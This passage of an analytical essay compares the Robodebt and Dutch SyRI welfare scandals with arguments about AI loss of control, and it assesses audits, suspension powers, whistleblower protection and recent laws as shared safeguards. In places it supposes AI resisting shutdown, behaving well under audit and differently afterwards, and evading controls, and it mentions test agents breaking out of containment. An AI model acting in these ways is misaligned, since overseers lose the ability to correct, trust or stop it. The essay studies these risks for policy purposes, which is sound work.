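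Suppose a dangerous system has to get past five checks, each with a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If all five rely on the same department's account of the facts, they may fail together, which would raise the chance to nearly 50 per cent. Robodebt's checks were much closer to the second case. Cabinet relied on what Human Services told it, the Ombudsman relied on both departments, and ministers then relied on the Ombudsman. A company with an internal safety team, a board and an external evaluator could have the same weakness if all three depend on the same group of engineers for information.

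Delay might also do more harm with advanced AI. The Royal Commission thought that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, but the government took almost three more years to end the scheme. It could then refund the money, though nothing could make up for the deaths. A system that acted quickly, or that made itself hard to switch off, might leave much less time to stop it.

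The officials who ran Robodebt were in no danger of receiving a robodebt, while the head of an AI company would presumably die in an extinction caused by AI, which weakens the analogy. Self-interest ought to make that person more careful, but how much more depends on whether they believe the warnings and whether they expect a competitor to build the same system if they stop. Robodebt offers no evidence about this kind of competition. It does support the claim that people can go on running a harmful system after others have explained the harm to them. That claim is about management and politics. It is a reason to work on the accountability of AI companies, but it is not evidence that machines will escape human control.

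### What the oversight reading leaves out

Robodebt's sponsors intended to do without the officers, since that was how the scheme would save money. The phrase "loss of oversight" makes this sound like an accident, as if people meant to keep watch and failed, and an account that mentions only weak checks leaves out the people who weakened them. The political climate helped. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* recalls that Tony Abbott, before he became prime minister, said he wanted to be able to tell public servants on his government's first day how to carry out its policies, instead of relying on them to tell ministers. Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop". In the preface, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner remarks on how far public servants would go to oblige ministers who wanted savings, and on the "dishonesty and collusion" that kept the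 legal problem hidden.

It also leaves out the stigma attached to people on benefits, which affected how well the checks worked. Complaints are a form of oversight, and by January 2017 the newspapers were full of them, but they only work as warnings if officials are prepared to believe them. Moynihan quotes the Human Services minister, Alan Tudge, telling people on television that "you may end up in prison", and describes how government statements blurred the line between an overpayment and deliberate fraud. The Attorney-General's Department notes that the Royal Commission heard that welfare fraud was minuscule. If ministers present claimants as likely cheats, even thousands of complaints from people who say they owe nothing can look like lies. It is hard to imagine the same software lasting until 2019 if it had sent false tax bills to company directors.

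Finally, accounts of people losing control tend to leave out the people who regained it. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister in December 2016 with most of the criticisms that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later accepted. Victoria Legal Aid acted for both Masterton and Amato, and the Royal Commission singled out the public interest work of legal aid commissions and community legal centres during those years. Carney's article led to legal advice that could have ended the scheme 15 months early. In the Netherlands, civil rights groups and a trade union brought the SyRI case. The childcare parents had help from a persistent lawyer, Eva González Pérez, from reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and from two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, who kept asking questions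 after ministers gave unsatisfactory answers.

These people mostly knew less about the systems than the officials did. Masterton could not see how the department had calculated her debt, and the SyRI claimants never saw the risk model. But they did not answer to the ministers responsible, and some could make the government explain itself to a judge. Critics of digital welfare can fairly point out that safety advocates seldom mention these people when citing the cases as failures of oversight.

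## Which safeguards would serve both sides?

The common-cause argument holds that present harms and extreme risks share causes. If so, a measure that removes one of those causes should reduce both. One test is to ask whether a particular safeguard would have stopped Robodebt or SyRI and whether it would also help people keep control of a very capable AI system. Most of the candidate safeguards come from two proposals for common ground, one from the safety side and the other from a researcher who has sharply criticised that side.

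### Brauner and Chan's four interventions

After arguing that the two kinds of harm have common roots, Brauner and Chan propose four remedies:

1. The public should have more control over computing power and data. Governments could, for example, monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and for what.
2. Independent auditors should examine how AI laboratories work. A standards body would write the requirements, national agencies would enforce them, and an international organisation would make them universal.
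3. The law should require meaningful human oversight of critical AI decisions, and AI should stay out of very risky uses such as lethal autonomous weapons.
4. Companies should spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe and studying its social effects. Governments should also give much more money to groups outside the industry, because companies may cut such research when the market turns.

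The first remedy fits the welfare cases badly. Brauner and Chan support it by mentioning that welfare claimants lack a say, but they blame private companies for controlling the computing power and the data. In both Robodebt and SyRI the state held the data, and for SyRI the Dutch parliament had voted to let officials link it. This formal public control did very little for people on benefits.

Audits and human oversight carry over better, though an audit regime designed for AI laboratories would have to include government departments. Brauner and Chan's proposal for public funding of research outside industry also fits, though probably not in the way they had in mind. Public money paid for the legal aid lawyers who brought the cases that ended Robodebt's income averaging.

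### Dobbe's system-safety approach

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that deals with software in aircraft and other dangerous machinery. It treats harm as a product of software, people and institutions together, so examining a program alone cannot show that it is safe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) builds on seven lessons from the engineer Nancy Leveson. One is that reliable software is not necessarily safe. Leveson found that nearly all serious accidents involving software came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

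Robodebt caused harm even though its division was correct every time. Conversely, planes fly safely even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

The most practical part of the approach is the "process model", four conditions that anyone controlling a process has to meet. Dobbe applies them to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Robodebt met only one of them:

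- **Goal:** the controller needs objectives and also limits that it must not cross. The law required evidence of a person's actual fortnightly income, but nobody built that limit into the scheme.
- **Action:** the controller must be able to change what happens. The department could raise, correct and cancel debts, so it met this condition.
- **Observation:** the controller must be able to find out what is happening. Annual totals could not reveal fortnightly earnings, and the department had not estimated how many debts were too high.
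- **Model:** the controller needs an adequate picture of the process. Averaging assumed steady pay, but many recipients had irregular work.

This is a useful diagnosis, and it doesn't depend on whether Robodebt counts as AI. Dobbe's account of the Dutch cases is less reliable. He writes that SyRI used statistical learning, which the state denied and the court could not check. He also gives AI a central role in the childcare scandal without mentioning the all-or-nothing repayment rule. Anyone who followed his recommendation to work out what a wrong accusation would do to a family's finances and health would soon have noticed that rule.

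Organisations under pressure to cut costs tend to let their safeguards weaken. Dobbe thinks this is predictable enough to manage with audits, accident investigations and systems for reporting problems. He is more cautious about human oversight, which can become a formality that leaves front-line staff to take the blame for a system they can't change. Leveson recommends giving operators several ways to intervene, letting them act in small steps, and making errors visible while people can still reverse them. A department following this advice would not have scaled up so quickly to 20,000 letters a week.

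The lesson that "blame is the enemy of safety" fits Robodebt least well. Staff report faults more readily if they don't expect punishment, and this would have helped the compliance officers who complained in 2016. But it is hard to see how a no-blame culture would have helped with managers who removed the word "averaging" from a draft for Cabinet. Dobbe denies that system safety excuses individuals, and recommends that organisations settle in advance who judges a risky act and how to appeal. This works in an organisation that wants to learn from its mistakes.

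Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, extends the argument to advanced AI. He criticises the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, for defining safety mainly as the absence of harmful outputs from a model. He considers "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because general-purpose models have so many uses that nobody can specify what they should and should not do. For safety-critical work he often prefers simpler models. Simple systems are easier to check, but Robodebt, which used very simple software, shows that someone outside still has to check them.

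Safety advocates can accept system-safety analysis without agreeing with Dobbe about extreme risk, which he has dismissed as science fiction. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test that people had designed and failed to contain. A system-safety analysis would have covered the containment as well as the model.

### Eight measures against the cases

The table below assesses eight measures that people on one side or the other might support. "Caught" means stopped, or exposed much earlier. Each entry assumes the measure is properly enforced.

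| Measure | Would it have caught Robodebt? | Would it have caught SyRI? | Does it bear on loss of control of advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis published before launch | Probably: officials would have had to defend averaging in public, against their own lawyers' advice | No: SyRI had published legislation, and the legislation was the problem | Hardly: permission to run a system doesn't show that anyone can control it |
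| Independent audit | Yes, if auditors compared debts with payslips instead of trusting the department | Probably: an auditor with access to the risk model could have tested it for discrimination | Partly: auditors can inspect a laboratory's precautions, but tests of the model itself may miss dangers |
| Regulator's power to suspend | Yes, by early 2017, if the regulator had made its own legal assessment | Possibly: the privacy regulator had objected to the plans, but would have needed grounds to override legislation | Yes, as long as people can still switch the system off |
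| Right to human review | Partly: it would have corrected debts one at a time, for people who asked | No: the authorities didn't have to tell people they were on the register | Little: it corrects decisions about individuals, not what an AI agent does unobserved |
| Incident reporting | Yes: many people would have reported the same fault | Unlikely: people who didn't know about a report had no incident to describe | Partly: it collects near misses, but a first disaster may come without one |
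| Protection for whistleblowers | Probably: lawyers knew of the problem in 2014 and compliance officers by 2016 | Unclear: an insider could have revealed the indicators, but might have seen nothing wrong with them | Yes: a laboratory's staff may be the only people who know about a failed test |
| Capability testing of models | No: the software could only do arithmetic, and did it correctly | No: the danger came from the linked data and the secrecy | Yes: it looks for abilities such as evading controls |
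| Monitoring of computing power | No: the calculation needed almost none | No: linking government files doesn't take the computing power of a large AI model | Partly: it shows who is training large models, but not whether they are safe |

Four measures would help with Robodebt and are also relevant to loss of control: independent audits, a power to suspend, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. All four make organisations answerable to someone else, so this overlap supports only the half of the common-cause argument that concerns weak accountability. The other half concerns the difficulty of designing reliable AI. Capability testing addresses that difficulty most directly, but it would have done nothing for people on benefits.

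Publishing the scheme's legal basis would probably have stopped Robodebt sooner than any other measure, but this safeguard would do almost nothing to prevent loss of control over AI. A campaign limited to measures that serve both purposes would therefore leave out a safeguard that welfare claimants badly need.

Incident reporting works best when the same fault affects many people. If only one in 1,000 of the 433,000 people with wrongful debts under Robodebt had filed a report with an outside body, that body would have had 433 descriptions of the same problem. Robodebt produced plenty of complaints, but many went to the department that was causing them. Reports of near misses at AI laboratories would be fewer and more varied, so someone would have to investigate each one properly.

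### What current law provides

In August 2026, Australia wrote several of these measures, mostly in weak forms, into a new law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists automated administrative decisions among the things the bill would permit. The government spoke of using them to process claims and payments.

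Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher thought the bill went much further. Writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), they pointed out that it also allowed computers to make discretionary decisions, such as how much support a person needs. It removed the usual internal review of automated decisions by a more senior officer and instead let the head of the agency intervene when he or she saw fit.

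Parliament passed an amended version of the NDIS bill on 19 August. One amendment requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Another lets participants have a person review an automated decision, according to *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law*, a summary by the company Plan Partners. Ability News' *The end of the NDIS* reports that Senator David Pocock still considered the provisions on automated decisions unacceptable.

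Seven days is too short to prepare a court case, but lawyers could keep using the published details afterwards. If a notice in July 2015 had mentioned averaging, they would have known what was wrong with Robodebt more than a year before newspapers covered it. How much publication helps depends largely on which arrangements the agency has to publish and whether it must also explain their legal basis. Human review is a real improvement on the original bill, but it changes only individual decisions, just as tribunal rulings on Robodebt changed only individual debts.

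The law also strengthens protection for whistleblowers, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The commission presents this as a way to hold providers and their workers to account. The protection may not help an official who objects to their own agency's software, as happened in Robodebt.

In Australia, two algorithms determine how much home support older people get and how soon, and staff can't overrule them. A Senate committee wants the law changed immediately so that clinicians can, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Senators argued that the tools often underestimate what people need.

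New Zealand has chosen a narrower rule. Under a bill that passed its third reading in May 2026, the government says it will automate welfare decisions only where they are "straightforward and do not require discretion" (New Zealand Government, *Improving welfare system efficiency*, 2026). Santow and Sacher would have been less worried about a bill limited to such decisions. The limit is sensible for disability assessments, but it would not necessarily have stopped Robodebt. Deciding whether an average proves a debt requires judgement, but officials had settled that question for everyone before the software ran, and dividing annual income by 26 required no discretion.

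These laws cover particular programmes, whereas the Australian government's 2024–25 consultation was about automated decisions across the federal government. Santow and Sacher wanted the guardrails written into the NDIS bill, which suggests that no general law yet supplied them in June 2026. Australia's AI Safety Institute could give a regulator technical help, but the regulator would still need the power to suspend a welfare scheme and a reason to look at it.

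The European Union's AI Act imposes wider duties, but the ones that matter most to people on benefits have been postponed. The Act treats many AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk, and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

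Even without the delay, the Act would probably have missed Robodebt, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. SyRI might also have been excluded if the state was right that its indicators were fixed. The childcare model, which learned from past applications, would much more clearly be covered. Enforcement of the Act also relies heavily on product-safety standards, which Dobbe thinks concentrate on technical features and miss how an organisation uses a system. He also cites research showing that the technology industry is heavily represented in the bodies that write these standards.

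### How people have challenged AI systems

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, June 2026) gives some idea of when organisations accept demands like these. It examines 43 disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. The researchers chose these from 87 candidates they found in a public database of AI incidents, earlier research and the news. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because evidence was missing, and settled these together after finding more.

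The 43 cases include the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the pause letter of March 2023, but not Robodebt or SyRI. For the childcare scandal, Pi and colleagues record that the authority abandoned the system, institutions changed, and victims received compensation and restitution. These outcomes took eight years. For the pause letter, they record a symbolic outcome or none, within the year, though they credit the letter with stimulating discussion of regulation and safety audits.

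Their explanation is that people in disputes like the childcare scandal could point to harm that had already happened and to the institution that caused it. The signatories of the pause letter were trying to prevent future harm, and their demand conflicted with an industry's commercial interests. Publicity and famous supporters could not make up for these disadvantages.

The SyRI ruling suggests that people don't always need to prove harm if they have a legal right and a court that can enforce it. Similarly, in one of the 43 cases, San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, mainly as a precaution, though voters weakened the city's oversight of surveillance technology in 2024. Pi and colleagues recommend that people who fear future harm first build up evidence and secure procedural safeguards. Audits, incident reports and protected whistleblowers would produce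 such evidence, so they might help people worried about extreme risk more than another open letter would.

Winning a dispute may not be enough to get a system changed, so a regulator with the power to suspend a system also needs the means to check that the organisation has obeyed. In Idaho, disabled people sued in 2012 over a secret formula that set their care budgets. The state called it a trade secret, so the plaintiffs argued that they had been denied a fair chance to challenge the cuts. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula, but in March 2025 a court found the state in contempt for its delays, and the replacement was still unfinished in 2026.

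The researchers looked for well-documented and mostly prominent disputes, so we can't infer from their results how often challenges succeed. Like Dobbe, they attribute the childcare scandal largely to the algorithm.

### Objections from both sides

People who fear extreme risk can object that the shared measures are too weak. Audits and incident reports mostly help organisations correct mistakes after they appear, and Robodebt ran for years, so there was time to do that. A very capable AI system might behave well during an audit and differently afterwards, or cause irreversible damage the first time it fails. Dobbe himself cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. The objection seems right. The four shared measures would make it harder for a laboratory to hide a problem, but someone who expects AI to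 become dangerous soon will also want capability testing, monitoring of computing power and perhaps limits on what companies may train. Politicians might pass the shared measures and believe they had dealt with extreme risk.

Critics of digital welfare, by contrast, worry that a shared label such as "AI safety" would let laboratories speak for welfare claimants. Dobbe made a version of this objection after the Bletchley summit, in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He complained that the guest list left out groups already suffering from harmful systems. He also argued that testing and certifying models would give companies a veneer of safety while they kept their products secret. In his example, nine people died of salmonella poisoning after the chief executive of the Peanut Corporation of America kept having contaminated peanuts retested until the result came back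 negative.

The peanut scandal is a good argument against letting a company choose which test results to show, but a weaker one against testing, because an inspector who took samples independently and published every result could have found the salmonella. The Ombudsman's Robodebt investigation had a similar weakness because it relied on the department. An auditor of welfare systems or AI laboratories should be able to choose what to examine and publish the findings without the organisation's approval.

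Independent audits would still leave open who represents claimants. A laboratory could pass an honest audit of its model and then advertise it to a benefits agency as safe, although nobody had examined how the agency would use it. Dobbe wants vulnerable people to have "a seat at the table" when organisations design systems and decide how to control them. They would have more influence if welfare groups could also require an audit of a system already in use. In 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service could only write to the minister about Robodebt.
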